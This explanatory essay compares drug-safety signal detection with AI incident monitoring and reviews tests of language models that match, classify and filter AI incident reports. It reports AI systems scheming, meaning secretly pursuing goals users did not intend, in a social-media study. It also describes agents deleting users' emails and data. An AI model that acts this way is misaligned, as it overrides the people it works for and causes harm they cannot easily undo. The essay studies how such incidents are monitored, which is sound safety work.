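Most side effects never reach a database. In 2006 Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had estimated the share of side effects that went unreported. The median estimate was 94 per cent, and the middle half ran from 82 to 98 per cent, according to a summary in *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms*. For specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was 85 per cent.

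Doctors often fail to report even toxic epidermal necrolysis, a frequently fatal reaction in which the skin peels off as if burned. Canada's monitoring programme received reports of only 4 per cent of 674 episodes over six years, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*. The reports that do arrive can be misleading. *Why are there deadly drugs?* refers to documented cases in which companies disguised the nature of the reactions they reported.

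Under-reporting doesn't change the PRR if it is uniform. If people report 6 per cent of everything, all four numbers in the table shrink by the same proportion and the ratio stays the same. But rare reactions can still be missed. If 20 people taking a drug have liver failure and 94 per cent of cases go unreported, the agency can expect about one report. *Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances* describes a rule that requires at least three reports.

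Publicity makes reporting uneven. If a news story about the new drug prompted doctors to report 60 more cases of liver failure, the drug's ratio would jump from 4 to 15. Lawsuits can have the same effect. Thousands of people blamed the heartburn drug Zantac for their cancers in court, and it appears in 356,186 reports in Lakhan's count, more than the common diabetes drug metformin. That total may reflect the lawsuits more than harm from the drug.

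### Vioxx and the problem of common illnesses

Spontaneous reports are least useful when a drug makes a common illness more common. Merck began selling the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) in 1999 and withdrew it in September 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The decisive evidence came from a trial of 2,586 patients. Those taking rofecoxib had 1.50 serious events caused by blood clots per 100 patients a year, compared with 0.78 for those taking a placebo.

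A doctor with 50 such patients would expect one of these events about every two and a half years without the drug and every 16 months with it. No doctor could notice the difference, and a heart attack in an older patient with arthritis doesn't look like a side effect. Toxic epidermal necrolysis, by contrast, affects only one or two people in a million each year, so a doctor who sees a case immediately suspects a drug.

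Statistical screening would not have helped much. If doctors had reported heart attacks on rofecoxib as readily as any other event, a doubled risk would have produced a ratio of about 2, below the threshold of 3 used in the study of bone disorders. Many doctors would have blamed the patient's age and reported nothing, which would have lowered the ratio further. Experts reading the individual cases would also have struggled, because stopping a drug doesn't reverse a heart attack and many of the patients had other risk factors. Adding reviewers would not have solved this, because they needed a comparison with similar people who weren't taking the drug, which the reports didn't provide.

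One such comparison appeared in November 2000, almost four years before the withdrawal. In a trial of about 8,000 arthritis patients, heart attacks were about four times as common on rofecoxib as on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. The finding did not appear on the American label until April 2002, partly because the FDA had to negotiate such changes with manufacturers. In 2007 Congress gave it the power to order them. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues later estimated that rofecoxib had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The FDA's limited authority and disagreement over the evidence probably led to more deaths than any backlog of unread reports.

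Delays of this kind are hard to audit. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found problems with the completeness, timeliness and accuracy of the FDA's data on the safety issues it was tracking. Without reliable dates for each step, nobody can tell whether an issue waited for an expert or for a decision. The FDA introduced a standard process for new signals in April 2020 and opened 206 signals in 2023. Reports in its main database helped to identify or evaluate just over 60 of those signals.

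The FDA now also uses Sentinel, a system that draws on the insurance claims and health records of more than 300 million people. Because these records show who took a drug as well as who fell ill, researchers can detect an increase in a common illness that no individual doctor would notice.

### Using the ratio for AI incidents

Drug reviewers usually know what product a report is about. The European Medicines Agency's product dictionary has over 1.4 million entries, and regulators in many countries describe harms with the same medical dictionary. Lakhan still found several spellings of the same drug, and 38.5 per cent of the reports did not give the patient's age. But a tablet contains the same chemical from one year to the next, while a company can change a chatbot every week without changing its name. There is also no agreed list of AI harms, so one reviewer may record "emotional manipulation"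 where another records "unsafe advice".

Drug databases don't count users either, and the PRR needs only reports, so an agency could calculate it for AI systems. But the result would depend heavily on the comparison group. Suppose 12 of 100 reports about a companion chatbot involve self-harm, compared with 60 of 2,000 reports about all other AI systems. The PRR is 4. But many of those other systems are cars and cameras, which are unlikely to encourage self-harm. If 400 of the 2,000 reports are about other chatbots, and 48 of those involve self-harm, the PRR among chatbots is 1. The agency would have to choose the comparison group before looking at the results, so that it couldn't pick the group that gave the answer it wanted.

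Chatbots could also repeat the problem with rofecoxib. At the worldwide rate of about 9 suicides per 100,000 people a year, 45,000 of a chatbot's 500 million users would die by suicide each year even if it had no effect. Raising or lowering that rate by 1 per cent would cause or prevent 450 deaths a year. Experts who read the conversations in reported cases might find terrible answers, but they couldn't tell whether the chatbot had raised the rate, lowered it or left it unchanged. A company could learn more by introducing a safety change for randomly chosen users first, then comparing how often conversations in the two groups turn to self-harm.

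Reviewers of AI incidents have one advantage over drug-safety reviewers. A doctor can't safely give a patient a dangerous drug again, but a developer can run the same conversation through the old and new versions of a model hundreds of times without hurting anyone. Comparing the answers shows whether an update made harmful ones more common, but not whether a particular answer led someone to act.

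Makers of medical devices that use AI already have to report serious harms to the FDA. David Lyell and colleagues at Macquarie University analysed 266 reports about such devices from 2015 to October 2021. Problems with input data contributed to 82 per cent of the events. Mistakes in using the devices accounted for only 7 per cent of events but were about four times as likely to cause harm as faults in the devices. A reviewer who looked only for bad algorithms would have missed some of the most harmful cases.

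The FDA is now combining device, drug and other reports on one platform. According to the FDA, the seven databases being replaced handled about six million reports a year and cost $37 million to run. That is about $6 per report, not counting expert review.

### Borrowing from public health

In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose tracking each type of incident as health agencies track an epidemic, instead of calculating a ratio for each product. Like the AI Incident Database's editors, they warn that a rise in reports doesn't by itself mean AI has become more dangerous. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) addresses this problem by narrowing the question, for example to how self-harm linked to chatbots is changing, and estimating the trends in harm and use separately.

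Abraham and colleagues sort types of incident into six phases:

- no evidence that it has occurred
- rare
- expanding rapidly, without effective controls
- persistently common, without effective controls
- persistently common but under control
- rare and under control.

One proposal is for governments to send investigators to the types of incident that are expanding or persistently common without effective controls, and only monitor those in the first two phases. This would save much expert time, but the phases depend mainly on how common a harm is and how fast it is growing. If an AI model had helped one person to make a pathogen, that type of incident would be "rare" and would get only routine monitoring. A government using the phases would therefore need a separate rule for severity.

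Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check the method because companies testing them in California must report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared these records with incidents from the AI Incident Database, which depends on press coverage. The monthly numbers had a correlation of only 0.123, where 1 is a perfect match. Allowing for late press reports raised it to 0.199 at best. When the researchers assigned a phase to each month, the two sources agreed 15.3 per cent of the time, compared with 9.7 per cent expected by chance. Part of the mismatch arises because the database also includes crashes outside California and crashes involving Teslas under human supervision.

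The number of incidents in the database stayed flat between December 2020 and November 2024, while the number per million miles appeared to fall. The fall could easily have been chance (p = 0.274), but nobody could have looked for it without the mileage.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that a panel of experts should decide the phase, using statistics as one source of evidence. They tried this by reading the database's reports and picking out three turning points: the first incident involving a Waymo car in California, the expansion there of a rival company, Cruise, in 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. This is weak support for expert panels, because anyone who follows the industry knows these events and the researchers made the judgments themselves instead of convening an independent panel. A better test would give several panels the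 press reports without the official records, then check how often the panels agreed with the records and with one another.

The method is harder to check for deepfakes, because nobody keeps official counts. Abraham and colleagues estimated how widely people used deepfake tools by counting the users who had starred eight programs on GitHub. They found a lasting increase in risk from March 2022 and linked it to the release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion. But both programs came out in 2023, so they can't explain an increase that began the year before.

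Assigning the phase also required judgment. The six-phase rules classed deepfakes as common but under control. The researchers changed this to "without effective controls" because they knew of nothing that had structurally reduced the risk. They were probably right, but under their proposal that change would determine whether deepfakes were assigned investigators.

An agency could use some of vigiRank's features sooner than the PRR or the six phases, because they don't require a count of users or an agreed list of harms. It could rank AI reports by how complete and recent they are and whether they describe what happened. It could count independent sources instead of countries, treating ten news stories based on one court filing as a single source. It could then measure, as the Uppsala centre did, how many expert reviews it takes to find one problem worth acting on. It should also have experts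 read a random sample of the low-ranked reports, as with automated flags.

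## Tests of automated sorting of AI incident reports

Drug-safety agencies can screen reports with simple statistics because each report names a drug and a reaction. AI incident reports are mostly free text, so sorting them automatically requires software that can interpret written language. In tests from 2025 and 2026, software was very good at matching reports to known incidents and about as consistent as trained people at labelling them. The tests provide much less evidence about what the software missed, and none covered decisions about whether to call the police or a regulator.

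### Matching a report to its incident

When a new article reaches the AI Incident Database, an editor has to find out whether the database already covers the event. Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, built a search tool for this step. They used a copy of the database from October 2024, with 815 incidents and 3,805 reports. The tool converts the text of each report and each incident into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then compares two texts by the angle between their lists, a and b:

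similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

A score near 1 means the texts are about nearly the same thing. The tool ranks all the incidents by this score, and an editor would check the top few.

Russo and colleagues trained the tool on three-quarters of the reports and tested it on 475 others. It ranked the right incident in its top three for 98.2 per cent of them, missing about nine. With titles alone, the figure fell to 77.2 per cent, with about 108 missed. A conventional word search reached only 58.4 per cent, since two journalists can describe one event in different words. The model is small enough to run on an ordinary workstation, which matters for a database on a tight budget.

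An editor's real task is harder than this test, in which every report belonged to an incident already in the database. Each of the 815 incidents had a first report, so about one report in five had no existing incident to match when it arrived. The tool would still offer its three best guesses for such a report. It needs a cut-off below which it returns no match, and Russo and colleagues did not test one. An editor may also have written an incident's description from the same report used in the test, which would make the match easier to find.

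The researchers also fed in the training reports in date order, in five batches. Accuracy rose from 92.1 per cent after the first batch to 95.3 per cent after the last. They call the improvement consistent, although accuracy dropped to 88.3 per cent after the third batch. They left testing the tool in the editors' live workflow for future work, so nobody knows how much time it would save.

### What MIT's tracker labels

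After matching comes classification, which nobody has done by hand for the whole database. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, presented a tool that gives the job to a language model. It has since grown into the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which covers 1,600 incidents. For each one, the model chooses:

- one of seven risk domains, such as discrimination or malicious use, and one of 24 subdomains
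- the cause, including whether a person or an AI was responsible and whether the harm was intentional
- a severity rating for each of ten types of harm
- a risk level under the EU's AI Act, from minimal to unacceptable.

In a pilot study published in June 2026, MIT asked two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research to classify ten incidents separately. They followed the same instructions as the model and used only the reports. They then discussed their differences and agreed on a final label for each item. MIT compared the classifications of eight models with these labels.

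The reviewers often disagreed, most of all about severity. MIT measured their agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. A two-step disagreement counts four times as heavily as a one-step disagreement. The kappa was 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for the EU risk level.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, among others, matched or exceeded the reviewers' agreement on severity, domain and cause. The models did worst on the EU risk level, with four of the eight scoring below zero, or worse than chance. That label depends on legal definitions as well as what happened, and the models confused the definitions. MIT had Opus 4.6 read the models' explanations for their answers, especially the wrong ones, and suggest five clarifications to the instructions. With all five added, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the reviewers' agreement on every classification.

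However, MIT tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents it had used to write them. The result shows that the model can follow a correction, but not that it will classify new incidents correctly. MIT plans to hold some incidents back for a later test. The sample is also very small, so a model that gets 7 of 10 right could have a true success rate anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent.

### A comparison that favours the model

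MIT compared the models with the reviewers' final labels but compared the reviewers with each other, which makes the models look better than they are. If two reviewers each match the final label 80 per cent of the time and rarely make the same mistake, they will agree with each other only about 65 per cent of the time. A model that also matches the final label 80 per cent of the time is no better than either reviewer, but its score will be about 15 points higher. The MIT AI Risk Initiative makes the same kind of comparison when it describes the tracker's agreement with expert consensus as comparable to that between two experts. On its main page, the initiative says more cautiously that nobody has completed a systematic validation.

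Comparing the model with each person separately is fairer. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) did this in *When AI Fails, What's Next?* for a different task, labelling how companies, courts and others responded to incidents. GPT-5-mini, a small model from OpenAI, could give each incident up to five of 32 labels. Two people then labelled 300 of the incidents without seeing the model's answers or each other's.

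| Comparison | Labels in common | Identical sets of labels |
|---|---|---|
| The two people | 66% | 81 of 300 |
| Model and first person | 76% | 145 of 300 |
| Model and second person | 81% | 165 of 300 |

The first column of figures is the number of labels that both chose, divided by the number that either chose. The model agreed with each person more than the two people agreed with each other, so using it instead of a second person would probably not have made the labels less consistent. But all three worked from short statements that GPT-5-mini had extracted from the news articles, so an extraction error could affect the people's labels as well as the model's. In a separate check, 325 of 375 extracted statements (87 per cent) were faithful to the source, and the errors were concentrated in articles that weren't in English.

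Older accuracy figures are a poor guide to current models. In *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo was right 87 per cent of the time about what someone had done to repair a harm, and 79 per cent of the time about who had done it. Even the 2026 accuracy figures may be too low for today's best systems, since Anthropic has released newer models than Opus 4.6.

Human reviewers are as much of a problem as software when rating severity. If two informed reviewers have an agreement score of only 0.31, a queue ranked by severity will depend heavily on who did the rating. A model can be fairly consistent with itself, as Opus 4.6 was in giving the same answer on repeated runs 94 per cent of the time, although the cheaper Haiku 4.5 did so only 69 per cent of the time. MIT also warns that models tend to bunch their ratings in a narrow part of the scale, which leaves many cases tied. Both people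 and models would have less room for disagreement if asked whether anyone died or how many people lost money.

Software can also label a report sensibly but miscount the incidents in it. In August 2026 the OECD's automated monitor picked up a news story about a research group that had recorded more than 300 incidents in July. The resulting entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), has an AI-written summary and treats the story as a single event. The label is defensible because the story describes real harms, but anyone counting entries will count more than 300 incidents as one.

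### Collecting incidents from social media

The research group in that story is the Loss of Control Observatory, which the UK government's AI Security Institute funds. Its method comes from *Scheming in the wild* (2026), for which Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs searched the social network X for signs of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its users or developers did not intend. They looked for posts in which users had shared their own conversations with AI systems, rather than waiting for journalists to report incidents. The search covered 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026.

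A keyword search collected posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting misbehaviour or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. A cheap language model then removed posts that looked irrelevant. Claude Opus 4.6 read the rest, including any text in screenshots, and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. Posts that scored at least 5 were kept, and software grouped those about the same event.

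| After this stage | What remained | Time to read it at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 3,391,950 posts | 56,500 hours |
| First filter | 183,420 posts | 3,060 hours |
| Score of 5 or more | 895 posts | 15 hours |
| Merging duplicates | 698 incidents | 12 hours |

One person could read the 895 posts in two days, but reading everything the search collected would take about 30 people a year. No charity or small agency would pay for that, so without the software most of these posts would have gone unread.

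In a small human check, two experts scored 52 posts, with a weighted kappa of 0.70 between them. Nine models scored the same posts, and Opus 4.6 came closest to the experts' consensus, at 0.77. This comparison favours the model for the same reason as MIT's. The researchers also chose the 52 posts to include examples of each behaviour they sought, so clear cases were far more common than in the real stream, where only one post in 205 passed.

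False positives are a risk here, as in any search for something rare. If Opus 4.6 wrongly passed 0.2 per cent of the posts that should have failed, about 365 of the 895 posts it passed would be mistakes. A test on 52 posts can't detect an error rate that low. Someone would have to read a random sample of the 895, which would take an afternoon.

The software made errors when merging duplicates. It first grouped posts with similar wording, then merged groups that mentioned the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days. This worked well for 112 posts about one viral story, in which an agent deleted a user's emails. But it also combined six unrelated cases of Claude deleting people's data into one incident and counted another event as two. To correct these mistakes, the researchers checked every group of three or more posts, but not groups of two. The corrections raised the total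 from 690 to 698. The researchers call this check manual but list Opus 4.6 as the tool for it, so it is unclear how much of it people did.

### Speed compared with press-based databases

The pipeline found 65 incidents in its first month and 319 in its last, while the AI Incident Database added 109 from February to April. The gap has stayed wide since then. The Observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026), and Atherton counts 148 additions to the database for May, June and July combined.

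However, the two totals measure different things. Of the 698 incidents, 516 had the lowest passing score, meaning the evidence was partial, the behaviour was minor or the account was somewhat doubtful. Most of the harm was limited or easy to undo, so many of these cases might fail the database's harm test. The pipeline also covers only one kind of failure on one platform, so it would not help with a biased hiring tool whose victims never see a transcript.

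Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that posts could reveal an incident within minutes, while existing databases can take months. This is plausible because users often post soon after something goes wrong, but the paper doesn't report how long it takes to get from a post to a decision. Software can read a screenshot in seconds, but checking whether it is genuine may mean contacting the person who posted it and waiting for a reply. In an emergency, that wait could matter more than the time the software saves.

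### Checking what the software rejected

The first filter discarded more than 3.2 million posts. The researchers had told the model to keep anything borderline, but they do not report checking the posts it discarded. Any case the filter missed would go unnoticed, because nobody has a reason to look at those posts again.

Reading a random sample of the rejected items, a precaution that also suits automated flags, puts a limit on how many cases the software could have missed. Say the software has rejected 10,000 items, and reviewers read 300 of them and find no serious case. If a share p of all the rejected items were serious, the chance of drawing 300 harmless ones would be

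(1 − p)³⁰⁰

This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 1 per cent, so the reviewers can be 95 per cent confident that the miss rate is no higher than about 1 per cent. There may be no serious cases among the 10,000, but a sample of 300 can't rule out as many as about 100.

| Items sampled, none serious | Serious cases there could still be | Review time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 300 | 17 hours |
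| 300 | About 100 | 50 hours |
| 1,000 | About 30 | 167 hours |

If reviewers find one serious case in the sample of 300, the best estimate is 33 missed cases in the 10,000, and the upper limit rises to nearly 160. The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise a serious case when they read one. If they would recognise only four out of five, the upper limit when they find none in the sample is about 125.

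In a study by Popchanovska and colleagues, GPT-5-mini set aside 2,803 of 9,705 incident entries because it found no response to an AI incident in the article. A check of 100 random articles included 26 of these entries and judged all 26 decisions correct. With a sample that small, up to 11 per cent of the 2,803, or about 300 entries, could still be wrong. The checker was another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, rather than a person. Nine more entries dropped out later because the model's output was in the wrong format. An organisation can catch that kind of loss by counting the items that enter and leave each stage.

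Random sampling works badly when serious cases are extremely rare. To show that the filter on X had missed no more than 90 relevant posts, a tenth of the number the pipeline found, people would have to read about 107,000 rejected posts and find no relevant ones. At a minute per post, that is a year's work for one person. Reviewers could use their time better by reading mostly items just below the cut-off, where mistakes are most likely, and fewer of the rest. This would still not reveal posts that the keyword search left out, such as those that described an incident without a screenshot or a link.

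### When people and models make the same mistake

Adding a human reviewer protects against the software's errors only if the reviewer is willing to disagree with it. A tired reviewer who sees "low severity" beside a report may read it less carefully. None of these projects was designed to measure this. The closest thing to evidence is a result in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, which compared labels from an older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, with people's. One person's labels for chatbot incidents matched the model's perfectly, and no other pair of raters agreed completely. The researchers suspected that the person had seen the model's labels while rating, and they did not rely on the result.

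One suspicious match proves little, but an organisation could easily test its own reviewers. It could put deliberately wrong labels on 20 old cases, mix them with correctly labelled ones, and compare reviewers who see the labels with reviewers who don't. If seeing the labels makes reviewers miss errors they would otherwise catch, they should write down their own judgment before seeing the label. This uses up some of the time the software was meant to save, so it makes most sense for cases where a mistake would be serious.

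Using several models is a cheaper safeguard, but their agreement is weaker evidence of a correct label than it may seem. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) had three language models classify 6,639 incidents separately and recorded where all three agreed. If each model mislabels 100 of every 1,000 incidents, and the mistakes are unrelated, all three will be wrong about only one incident in 1,000. But models learn from much of the same text, and the same misleading headline may cause them all to make the same mistake. If 60 of each model's 100 mistakes fall on the same 60 incidents, and the models choose the same wrong label, they will agree on a wrong label for 60 incidents in 1,000.

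Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that averaging two models' scores never beat Opus 4.6 alone. This could be because the models shared errors or because the second model was worse. The OECD gives each event the label that most of its news articles received. When several newspapers reprint one agency's story, the labels on those articles can also share errors.

### Escalation

None of the projects tested whether software can decide which cases to escalate. Shaffer Shane and colleagues intended their scores only as a guide to what people should investigate next. Even a good severity rating would not settle whether to escalate a case. In June 2025, OpenAI staff read the same messages and disagreed about whether to call the police.

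An agency could still safely let a model move any report up the queue, because a mistake would only waste some of the reviewers' time. Letting the model close reports is riskier because nobody sees the mistakes. The agency should allow this only for types of report where people regularly read a sample of the closed cases, and should stop letting the model close reports of that type if the sample includes a serious case.
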